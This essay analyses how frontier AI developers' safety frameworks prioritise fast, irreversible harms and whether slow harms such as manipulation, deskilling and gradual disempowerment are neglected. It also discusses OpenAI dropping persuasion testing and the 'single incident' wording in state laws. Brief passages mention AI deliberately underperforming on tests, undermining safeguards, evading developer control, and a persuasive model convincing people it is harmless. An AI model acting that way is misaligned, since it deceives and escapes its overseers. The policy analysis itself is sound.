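# Whether testing first for fast, irreversible AI harms neglects slow, cumulative ones

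## How developers choose which harms to test for first

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They focus on a few dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up their own development or escape human control. Each could cause damage that is sudden or impossible to undo.

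Critics of testing first for fast, irreversible harms point to cumulative harms, which build up over years of ordinary use from many contributions that may each be small or acceptable alone. Examples include manipulation, the loss of human skills, the erosion of shared knowledge and the loss of human influence over institutions. Critics worry that these harms may become irreversible before anyone has tested for them. Judging this criticism requires some knowledge of how developers test and the rules they use to set priorities.

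### Tests, thresholds and safety frameworks

A pre-release capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests of how far a model lowers the barriers to making a biological weapon. Testers ask the model for sensitive information about five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and some questions concern how to fix failed laboratory procedures. They also check whether the model can operate tools itself, for instance by ordering precursor materials online. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

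A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which the developer must act. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and to having safeguards for a Critical model during development. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time, having concluded that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

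A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first ones in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of their policies contained capability thresholds. The dangers most common to the twelve policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

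### Why testing effort is limited

OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model that its Preparedness Framework covers. If the results are worrying or unclear, an internal committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts, independent evaluators or experiments in a biology laboratory. Deep dives take more time and specialist staff than automated tests, and new models now arrive more quickly. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that it can improve its models more often than before, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep pace.

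Some tests are also impossible for a company to carry out alone. In its framework, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier reserved for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

The work that follows a test is a larger burden than the test itself. OpenAI uses the term "tracked category" for a capability area that it measures and prepares safeguards for with each covered release. Every tracked category needs a threat model, which is a detailed account of who might do what with the model and how harm would follow. It also needs thresholds, evaluations that can detect when a model reaches them, and safeguards strong enough to permit release. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so each added category creates another possible reason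 to stop development.

Developers cite this scarcity as a reason to be selective. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) argues for concentrating on the most urgent catastrophic outcomes rather than spreading effort across many theoretical risks that its technology may never present. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, similarly argues in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that sorting risks by severity and scale lets a company match resources to likelihood and impact. The Forum adds that many developers also have broader risk policies, and that a safety framework provides extra scrutiny for the worst cases.

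### The published criteria

Meta set out four conditions in February 2025 and requires a risk to meet all of them. OpenAI published five in April, noting in a footnote that it had drawn partly on Meta's. OpenAI is now revising its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Frontier Model Forum's list of June 2025 is looser, describing four features of the risks for which safety frameworks are "especially valuable".

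| | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | *Plausible*: staff can identify a causal pathway and simulate at least one threat scenario along it | *Plausible*: staff can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables | *Credibility*: a credible pathway to extreme harm exists, even if the harm is unlikely |
| Measurement | No separate condition | *Measurable*: capability tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm | No separate condition |
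| Size | *Catastrophic*: the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | *Severe*: a plausible threat model leads to severe harm | *Severity and scale*: many people could suffer severe harm, or economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars |
| Novelty | *Net new*: existing tools do not allow the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | *Net new*: the same condition, judged against tools such as those of 2021 and without frontier AI | *Heightened marginal risk*: the model does more than match existing tools such as search engines |
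| Timing and repair | *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the impact at once when the outcome occurs, or no feasible remedy can prevent it | *Instantaneous or irremediable*: nearly the same wording | *Velocity and irreversibility*: impacts could be instantaneous, or potentially irreversible once triggered |

Only OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for severe harm in its own framework. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its threshold for economic damage is about ten times the Forum's and well above that of the British government's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites for comparison. Under the Register, an event is catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000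 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. All these thresholds are defined by casualties or economic damage, so a harm such as the loss of a skill across a profession has no obvious place on the scale until somebody estimates how much of either it causes.

The novelty condition concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. If a developer compares each new model with the latest ones on the market, it may miss the risk that builds up through a long series of small increases. The Forum calls this problem "risk creep".

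Of the three lists, only OpenAI's explicitly requires that a risk be measurable, though Meta's requirement for a scenario that its staff can simulate has a partly similar effect. A plausible and severe harm can fail OpenAI's requirement because nobody has built a test that developers can use before release to estimate how much of the harm to expect. Such a test is easier to build for a laboratory procedure, where a model's answers are right or wrong, than for an effect that appears only after millions of people have used a product for several years.

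### Speed and irreversibility

The last row of the table combines speed of onset with irremediability, which can occur separately. Speed of onset is how quickly a harm reaches a severe scale after its cause appears. A harm is irremediable if no feasible measure can repair it. The two properties give four combinations, shown here with an invented example of each.

| | Repairable | Beyond repair |
|---|---|---|
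| **Fast** | An AI-assisted attack locks a company's computers overnight, and the company restores them from backups | An attacker uses AI to design and release a highly contagious new pathogen, which kills large numbers of people |
| **Slow** | Accountants who rely on AI for several years lose practice at a task, and retraining brings the skill back | Over decades a society hands so many decisions to AI systems that people no longer have the means to take them back |

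Meta and OpenAI both join the two properties, speed and irreversibility, with an "or". Read literally, their condition excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable, so a slow harm that nobody could undo would satisfy it. To become a tracked category at OpenAI, such a harm would still have to pass the other four tests.

The Frontier Model Forum is less consistent. It titles its fourth feature "velocity and irreversibility" but defines it with an "or", and elsewhere in the same report it describes the frameworks as covering risks that are "severe and irreversible". The Forum's reason is that such risks typically show few signs before they appear in full, so developers may have no time to react. This explains the concern with speed better than the concern with permanence, since a permanent harm can still come with years of warning.

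OpenAI has at least once chosen to track a risk because the harm might be irremediable, without claiming that it would be instantaneous. When it made AI self-improvement a tracked category, it described the risk as "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable". But it was concerned about a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities, so the decision is weak evidence of how the company would treat a harm that took twenty years.

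Meta's practice is harder to interpret. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company announced the successor to its 2025 document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework keeps the timing condition word for word, but adds below the criteria that some catastrophic harms may not meet all four, for example because they "unfold gradually" or are partly remediable, and that Meta deals with these through other processes. Read literally, the timing condition would exclude a gradual harm only if it were also remediable. Either Meta applies the "or" in the condition more strictly than the wording suggests, or it has in mind harms that fail for some further reason.

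Yet Meta does test for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, even though it accepts that it may not be able to foresee what the final harm would be or when it would come. It does this by testing for an earlier step in the causal chain, the failure of the methods people use to evaluate and monitor the system.

The condition is also hard to apply to slow harms. Both companies ask what happens once the outcome has been "realized", which suits an event with a date, such as an attack, but deskilling has no such date. If an assessor takes the outcome to be the day when nobody is left who can do the work or teach it, the harm is irreversible and meets the condition. If the assessor takes it to be the first year of declining practice, the harm is mild and reversible and does not meet it. Deskilling may also move from the left-hand column of the table to the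 right over the years, while a capability test is run on one model before one release.

### The harms in dispute

Four gradual harms are at issue.

- **Manipulation** is the use of AI to change what people believe or do by exploiting their weaknesses or getting around their judgement, and it overlaps with the persuasion risks that OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025.
- **Epistemic erosion** is a decline in a society's ability to produce, check and share reliable knowledge.
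- **Deskilling** is the loss of a human skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task.
- **Gradual disempowerment** is a structural harm, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

Both sides agree that, before releasing a model, a company should test whether the model could help someone make a pandemic weapon. They disagree about whether putting fast, irreversible harms first leaves slow ones unexamined during the years when people could still reverse them, or whether slow harms develop gradually enough for governments, researchers and the companies themselves to notice and respond by other means.

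## The case for putting fast and irremediable harms first

Most defenders of the developers' priority accept that slow harms matter, but they argue that testing before release does the most good against fast, irreversible ones. Their reasons concern how much time there is to respond, which decisions a test can change, which effects a model test can measure, and the need to keep a binding list of risks short.

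### Warning time

Many technologies become safer because engineers release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this "observe and mitigate" and recommend it for most risks from AI. Under the plan, Google DeepMind would release a system in stages to a widening group of users. At each stage, the company would look for harm through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find flaws, then add stricter safeguards against any problems it found. Shah and colleagues warn that rules made too early can backfire, citing airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

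Learning from incidents fails when the first incident is the catastrophe. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not set off a bomb to find out, so they had to rule out the danger by calculation. Shah and colleagues use this case to show why severe harms call for precaution. The same reasoning applies to an engineered pandemic, because lessons from the first outbreak would come too late for the people it killed.

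The Frontier Model Forum argues for preventive measures because some harms could come without warning and some could be permanent. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) adds that many potential risks from AI have not emerged yet but could do so quickly, so policymakers have no record of past damage to learn from.

Some safeguards also take a long time to build. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses abilities that should trigger costly protections once a model has them. These include securing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft by well-funded attackers, and making the model reliably refuse dangerous requests. Karnofsky describes reliable refusal as an unsolved problem. A company that began this work after the first attack would be far behind. Testing during development can prompt it to start earlier.

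Karnofsky uses fraud to show how the argument applies to harms that leave time to react. An AI model might be very useful to fraudsters, but early cases would probably lead banks to spend more on detection, including AI detection, before losses became enormous. He therefore asks how much damage a capability could do after people had begun to respond. To qualify, a threat needs a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. A pandemic weapon qualifies easily because the damage could run to trillions of dollars.

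The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI's framework, accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out of the framework. But he doubts that this applies to persuasion, because people might be unable to stop or undo it once it had begun.

### The arithmetic of delay

A simple formula shows how much speed matters. Suppose a harm doubles every *d* days, and *L* days pass between its detection and an effective response. In the meantime it grows by a factor of

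2^(*L*/*d*)

If a response takes effect 90 days after somebody notices a harm, a harm that doubles every 5 days will double 18 times in that period and grow about 262,000-fold, while one that doubles once a year will grow about 1.2-fold. If each affected ten people when it was noticed, the fast harm would affect about 2.6 million people by the end of the 90 days, and the slow one about twelve. The table gives more illustrative figures.

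| Time the harm takes to double | Growth over a 90-day lag | Growth over a 45-day lag | Time until the harm is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | About 262,000-fold | 512-fold | 17 days |
| 30 days | 8-fold | About 2.8-fold | 100 days |
| 365 days | About 1.2-fold | About 1.1-fold | 3.3 years |

Halving the lag reduces the growth factor to its square root. This prevents a lot of growth when the harm is fast but very little when it is slow, so preparing to respond quickly helps more against fast harms. But even with a 45-day lag, the fastest harm in the table grows 512-fold. Testing before release can do better, because the developer can put safeguards in place before the harm begins.

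Real harms do not double at a constant rate for long. An epidemic slows as people change their behaviour or as fewer people are left to infect. A cyberattack may do all its damage within an hour, in which case no realistic response is fast enough.

A 90-day lag is not an especially pessimistic assumption. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines a firm's programme for evaluating an AI deployment over five months. New findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed the live system only three times. The study suggests that the firm was limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, although a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. Governments and professions would usually need longer than a firm updating its own software.

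The reassuring figure for slow harms depends on three assumptions. People must notice the harm while it is small, since a 1.2-fold increase in a very large harm is also very large. They must be able to identify its cause, or they will not know what to change. And they must remain able to respond as the harm grows. Fraud fits these assumptions fairly well, because banks can see their losses and keep the staff and systems to act on them. Deskilling fits less well, because a profession that loses a skill may also lose the people who could teach it again.

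A slow harm may also speed up. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off a cycle of accelerating progress, leaving people very little time to notice and react to problems. They assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power rise gradually, but they make no assumption about how fast capabilities will grow in calendar time. If faster progress made a harm that doubles yearly start to double every 30 days, it would grow 8-fold over a 90-day lag instead of 1.2-fold. The defence of waiting is therefore weaker if AI progress accelerates, which many of its supporters consider possible.

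### What a test result can change

A test has practical value only if somebody would act differently depending on its result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises designers of safety tests to establish which decisions depend on a test before they build it. *Reliability of AI Agents* states formally that evaluation has value only through a repair that depends on it.

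An example with invented figures shows how this favours tests for fast harms. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, that releasing a model with this ability would cause $50 billion of damage, and that holding it back to add safeguards would cost $1 billion. Releasing the model untested has an expected cost of $1 billion (2% of $50 billion), and holding it back untested also costs $1 billion. With a perfect test, the developer holds the model back only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost falls to $20 million (2% of $1 billion) and the test is worth $980 million.

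Now suppose that the $50 billion is the cost of a gradual decline in professional skill, to which dozens of companies' products contribute. Holding back this one model would reduce the decline by 1%, saving $500 million at a cost of $1 billion. A developer weighing these costs would release the model even if it knew the decline was coming. Since no test result could change that decision, the test would be worth nothing in making it.

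In a recent case, a test result affected decisions before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This evidence and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, added urgency to OpenAI's work on monitoring and containing models throughout training.

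The argument is weaker when a developer has more options than release or delay. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, says a developer can also change how it trains the model, train a weaker one or adjust the deployment plan. If a test showed that users of a product were losing a skill, an easy change to the product might help, and the test would then have some value.

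Fast harms can also depend on what other companies do. Shah and colleagues note that if one developer adds safeguards and its competitors do not, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Decision value depends on how much one developer's choice affects the outcome. That influence is often greater for fast harms, but speed alone does not determine it.

### What a model test can measure

Researchers can at least describe a good experiment for weapons. In Karnofsky's version, they would ask capable people without deep expertise to produce and release a biological or chemical weapon. One group would have the AI model, while a control group would have only resources such as search engines and textbooks. Nobody could run this experiment safely, but researchers can replace a dangerous pathogen with one that cannot spread between people and is similarly difficult to work with in the laboratory.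 If the group with the model did much better, the researchers could attribute the difference to the model.

No similar experiment exists for a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. Researchers cannot give a model to one society and withhold it from an identical one, and the outcome would depend on laws, employers, schools and rival products as well as on the model. Shevlane and colleagues left structural risks out of their paper because, they argue, model evaluation is less informative about risks that depend so heavily on factors outside the model.

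Shah and colleagues also exclude structural risks, and they name gradual disempowerment as an example. They exclude these risks because each tends to need its own approach, often including new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily create. They add that governance, which their technical paper leaves out, is at least as important as technical work.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that the most consequential effects of AI develop over time in real settings, where people adapt to a system or rely on it too much, and that tests of model capabilities largely overlook them. The paper concludes that evaluators should change how they work. Defenders of putting fast, irreversible harms first agree that the tests miss these effects, but conclude that pre-release tests should be used for other risks.

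Gekker and colleagues say that a good capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond strongly to a threat. Experts should also be able to agree from the results on whether a model has crossed it. This last condition would be hard to meet for epistemic erosion, because experts would first have to agree on how much of the decline came from one model.

Yet not all measurable harms are fast. Karnofsky includes persuasion among his proposed triggers. He suggests asking experts to build the most effective AI campaign they can, randomly assigning volunteers to that campaign or a conventional one, and comparing the cost per changed vote. Shevlane and colleagues list persuasion and manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, and they count a significant erosion of public discourse and widespread disempowerment as extreme harms.

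Before a model's release, an experiment like Karnofsky's could measure the effect of one campaign, but not the effect of ten years of daily conversation. Difficulty of measurement is therefore a better reason to leave out long-term drift than to leave out persuasion altogether. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it cited measurement but also said that many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

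Measurements of weapons risk are also limited, since Karnofsky acknowledges that an AI that passes a test in a controlled environment may not increase danger in the world. Weapons risk is still easier to measure than slow, cumulative harm because researchers can narrow that gap with better experiments, while they have no equivalent experiment for a whole society.

### Why defenders want a short list

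Defenders of a narrow scope worry that if a framework covered every harm, its developer would stop treating it as binding. With dozens of thresholds, some of them vague, a model would nearly always be close to crossing one. The company would then have to stop releasing models or treat the thresholds as advice, and commercial pressure would favour the latter.

Research on testing supports parts of this reasoning. Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict test can restrict useful models and make people lose trust in the test before a real danger appears. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI products, observes that each added evaluation makes the overall results harder to interpret. It recommends giving every evaluation a clear role. Some should only help developers find and fix a weakness, while others should be able to block a launch because they detect rare but damaging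 failures.

Vague thresholds are a problem even for the risks that frameworks already cover. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reviews criticism that loosely defined capability levels may fail to trigger safeguards. For example, observers could reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. They would find it even harder to agree on a threshold for the erosion of shared knowledge. But Pistillo also reports the complaint that frameworks should cover more types of risk, including those already present.

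The Frontier Model Forum adds a political reason for keeping the list short. Many governments recognise the dangers of weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and international laws and norms sometimes apply to them. Views of other AI risks may vary more between cultures. A company can refuse to help build a nerve agent without taking a political side, but it would struggle to stay neutral when setting a limit on acceptable influence over voters.

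A short list can also cover risks it doesn't name. Karnofsky leaves out some capabilities because another one already serves as an early warning for them. For example, he uses the automation of AI research as an early warning of risks from AI systems that could do research in many fields. This works only where such a warning exists, and it is unclear which of the usual tests would provide one for deskilling.

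No one has shown that a narrow scope makes frameworks more binding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that frameworks can help manage some categories of risk with a credible pathway to harm, but calls their effectiveness uncertain. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers comply, there are no standard external audits, and companies have an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary promises.

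The argument from focus also concerns which tests should be able to stop a release. A company could study other harms without letting those studies stop one. OpenAI does this with its Research Categories, a lower tier for further research. In April 2025 the tier had five entries: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. None concerned gradual harm to people's skills, knowledge or influence.

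## The charge that slow harms are left out

Critics of a short list argue that some harms will grow outside it until nobody can undo them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some harms grow through steps that are each acceptable alone.
2. These harms become irreversible only after many steps have accumulated.
3. Tests that look for a dangerous output or a damaging incident cannot detect the steps adding up.
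4. By the time such a harm is severe enough to qualify for testing, it is too late to prevent.

If all four are true, a developer could pass every test it sets itself and still contribute to a permanent loss. The second premise also supports testing for fast harms first, because a harm that stays reversible for years leaves time to act. The charge therefore depends on the last two premises, which imply that nobody will use that time.

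Some evidence supports the first premise. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a long-term study based on workers' own accounts, describes skill loss as a chronic harm that has no early symptoms and grows alongside AI's usefulness. The study covers a single field of work and leaves measuring how fast skills decline and recover to later research, so it cannot settle whether the loss becomes irreversible.

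Researchers who assess severe risks concede the main point of the third premise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of frontier models, acknowledges that static evaluation cannot capture the cumulative effect of AI assistance over long periods. *Brainrot* (2026) surveys developers' technical documents and papers at leading AI conferences, and concludes that both have largely overlooked deskilling and addiction. But it also notes that academics and journalists have paid these harms considerable attention, so developers may be neglecting them even though others are not.

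The fourth premise is weaker. Safety frameworks do not require a harm to have happened already. Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with AI, but developers test for that risk, and OpenAI accepts in a footnote that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". A developer could also decide today that a slow harm would end in permanent loss, and start testing for it. The premise holds only if something delays that decision, most likely a lack of evidence. Researchers may be unable to work out how a slow harm would happen, or find a way to measure it, until much of it has accumulated.

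### The Trajectory Neglect Thesis

Three computer scientists at Arizona State University, Li, Jiang and Liu, make a recent version of the charge in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026). They define trajectory neglect as underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use, because safety work prioritizes vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. A trajectory includes the order and timing of uses, how the system adapts, and changes in the people or institutions using it, so a chat log records only part of it.

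Li and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and offer increasingly tailored reassurance, until the person finds it hard to consider other explanations. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens with every system.

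Critics argue that small failures can compound. A user who has come to trust an assistant may be more willing to share information when it asks, and details shared for separate tasks can reveal much more in combination. If so, a developer cannot estimate the total harm by measuring the harm from one reply and multiplying by the number of replies.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms attract less attention than catastrophes.

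- **Salience.** A catastrophe gives people a recognisable event to imagine. Investigators can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual change in someone's confidence or reliance on an assistant leaves no equally clear record.
- **Attribution.** If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both.
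- **Measurement.** Output tests often have a clear target and a repeatable scoring method. A study of people has to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline. An average can hide a harmed subgroup, while a poorly designed search for subgroups can produce false findings.

They argue that these difficulties make a harm harder to detect and are not evidence that it is absent. This is correct, but neither are they evidence that the harm exists. A company with a limited number of testers still has to compare the likely size of different harms, and the thesis includes no estimate that would help it do so.

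The argument from social media is that moderators who judge posts one at a time may find every post permissible even though the feed as a whole shows a user a persistently narrow range of views. Feedback also changes behaviour. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it later. What people see may change what they choose next, so a later choice is not always evidence of an independent preference. The effects also differ between people. Another study found that social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents and worse for others, with little or no association for the rest.

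Li and colleagues think that chatbots could tighten this loop. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new reply to the user's latest objection. It can infer fears and goals from ordinary conversation and, if it has a memory, use them in later sessions. The same assistant may advise a person on work, relationships and shopping, so an inference from one area could affect advice in another. Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis about design and acknowledge that nobody has shown the effects to be stronger than those of social media.

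The thesis is narrower than the four premises. Its main target is the inference that a system must be safe for sustained use because testers found nothing unacceptable in a sample of its outputs. That inference is plainly weak, but rejecting it does not show that any particular harm is growing or will become permanent. The thesis builds on earlier work on accumulative existential risk, the possibility that many lesser disruptions together cause an existential catastrophe, but it does not rank slow harms above sudden catastrophes. It also does not treat every change in a user as harm, since advice is often meant to change people and studies of AI companions report short-term reductions in loneliness.

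Li and colleagues argue that the evidence required should depend on the product's role, so a tool for an isolated task would need less study than a persistent personal adviser. This is their answer to the objection that studying long-term use is expensive and could delay useful products.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

OpenAI once tested for a risk close to the ones that critics say developers neglect. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and set four levels of risk for it. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, while a model could produce it at almost no cost.

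| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Comparable to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
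| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if its risk level after safeguards was medium or below, and to developing it further only if the level was high or below. A model's persuasiveness could therefore have been enough to block its release.

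Even so, the levels measured the power of a piece of content or a conversation, not how years of daily use might change someone's beliefs. The old category covered slow manipulation only indirectly, by testing for an ability that could contribute to it.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework rather than moving it to the lower research tier. OpenAI said that its rules already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and that it had built safeguards to support those rules. It said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities and to investigate misuse, including influence operations. It also thought that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for showing where digital content comes from. It added that the framework was for risks that met a specific definition of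 severe harm, and that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring after release.

The experts who spoke to Goldman and Kahn disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored context, since persuasion might be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said there might be a pattern of companies giving risks a lower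 priority just as their systems came close to posing them, which would be troubling.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more cautious and called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue". A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked for anonymity, defended OpenAI. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

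Mowshowitz objects on different grounds. He does not extend his concession about repairable harms to persuasion, because persuasion may leave people unwilling to repair the damage. A model at the 2023 Critical level could presumably convince the people who talked to it of many things, including that it was not dangerously persuasive. It might also convince other AI systems. He describes OpenAI's concerns about persuasion as "mundane and reversible" and doubts that the threat will stay that way.

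The argument is strongest for a model that can persuade almost everyone. Mowshowitz believes the danger starts well below that level, but he gives no evidence of where it starts. With a weaker model, people who had not used it, rival companies and governments could still notice the effects and respond. The harm would prevent its own correction only if it reached enough of the people able to act.

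### Which condition excluded persuasion

Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation for the removal, which was the condition that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". If he is right, the case directly supports the charge, because OpenAI would have dropped a risk for being slow. But OpenAI's explanation in its framework refers to its definition of severe harm and does not mention speed.

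The severity condition does exclude many of the harms that worried the critics. An election distorted by propaganda may not cause deaths, injuries or economic damage on the scale that OpenAI requires. But the condition requires only a plausible threat model. An AI model that could help someone control a nation-state, as OpenAI imagined in 2023, could plausibly help start a war that killed thousands. Severity is therefore a better reason for dropping the lower levels of persuasion than for dropping the highest.

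The difficulty of measuring persuasion may also have led OpenAI to leave it out, as the anonymous researcher suggests. But OpenAI's research tier includes capabilities that the company cannot yet measure rigorously, so persuasion would have fitted there if measurement had been the only difficulty. Its absence from that tier suggests that OpenAI either did not expect persuasion to cause harm on the required scale or preferred to deal with the risk elsewhere.

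The novelty condition is a weaker reason for exclusion. Governments and companies ran large propaganda campaigns long before 2021, but a risk can count as new if AI makes the outcome possible at a much lower cost, which was OpenAI's original reason for concern.

Speed may have been a factor, since OpenAI refers to "the criteria" without naming each one that persuasion fails. A gradual change in beliefs would not meet the "instantaneous" half of the timing condition, and people disagree about whether it would be irremediable. But removing that condition would probably not have kept persuasion in the framework, because the severity condition would have remained. The case shows that a developer can stop testing for a risk that may build up gradually, but it is weak evidence that slowness was the reason.

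The 2023 framework also had a standing process for finding "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that OpenAI had not yet identified. OpenAI said that its original list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The 2025 version provides for periodic reviews of the tracked categories, but Mowshowitz objects that revising a list once a risk becomes known does not replace treating unknown risks as a separate category. Losing the standing process may matter more for slow harms than the wording of any one condition, since it is often hardest to specify in advance how slow harms could lead to severe damage.

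### "Single incident" definitions in state law

American state laws on frontier models contain a more explicit limit. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

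- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A decline in professional skill would meet neither part of this definition, because it would not arise from a single incident and is not on the list of conduct. Removing the words "single incident" would therefore not be enough to bring it within the law.

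The wording matters more for harms made up of many similar acts. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, tricks a million people out of $1,500 each. The total loss is $1.5 billion, but if a court treated every theft as a separate incident, none would come close to the threshold. An earlier draft might have covered this case, because in July 2025 it referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That draft set the threshold for deaths and injuries at more than 100 people. The final act lowered that number but also narrowed which harms can be counted together.

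New York and Illinois have similar laws, both of which take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the bill for Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same "single incident" wording and the same three kinds of conduct. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition virtually identical to the other two.

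The three legislatures may not have decided independently to leave out slow harms. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the state's bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and the resulting compromise adopted much of California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's legislators had themselves drawn on developers' practice. In the act's findings, they describe published frameworks as an established industry practice and name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk.

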